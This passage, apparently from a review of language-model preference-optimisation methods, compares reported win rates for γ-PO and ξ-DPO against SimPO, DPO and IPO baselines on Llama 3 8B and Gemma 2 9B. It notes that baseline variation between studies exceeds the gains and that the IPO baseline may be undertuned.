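| Sun and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 46.8% | 54.3% | 55.4% |
| Sun and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | 61.3% | 67.8% | 70.9% | 72.0% |
| Fan and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 40.6% | 51.9% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
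| Fan and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | 62.6% | 70.4% | 72.4% | 75.4% |

The new method in the first two rows is the SimPO version of γ-PO, which strengthens the push on ordered pairs. In the last two rows it is ξ-DPO, which nearly removes that push. Both improve on SimPO by one to three points, but the DPO baseline on Llama 3 differs by five points between the two studies, which is more than either method gains.

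The large leads over IPO may be partly due to tuning. Fan and colleagues list four settings for IPO, with targets from Δ = 0.5 to 50. If the implementation summed log-probabilities over tokens, even the largest target is well below the 500 that worked best on UltraFeedback in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tuning study. ξ-DPO's lead over SimPO nearly disappeared on writing database queries, a task with checkable answers (69.0% correct against 68.7%).
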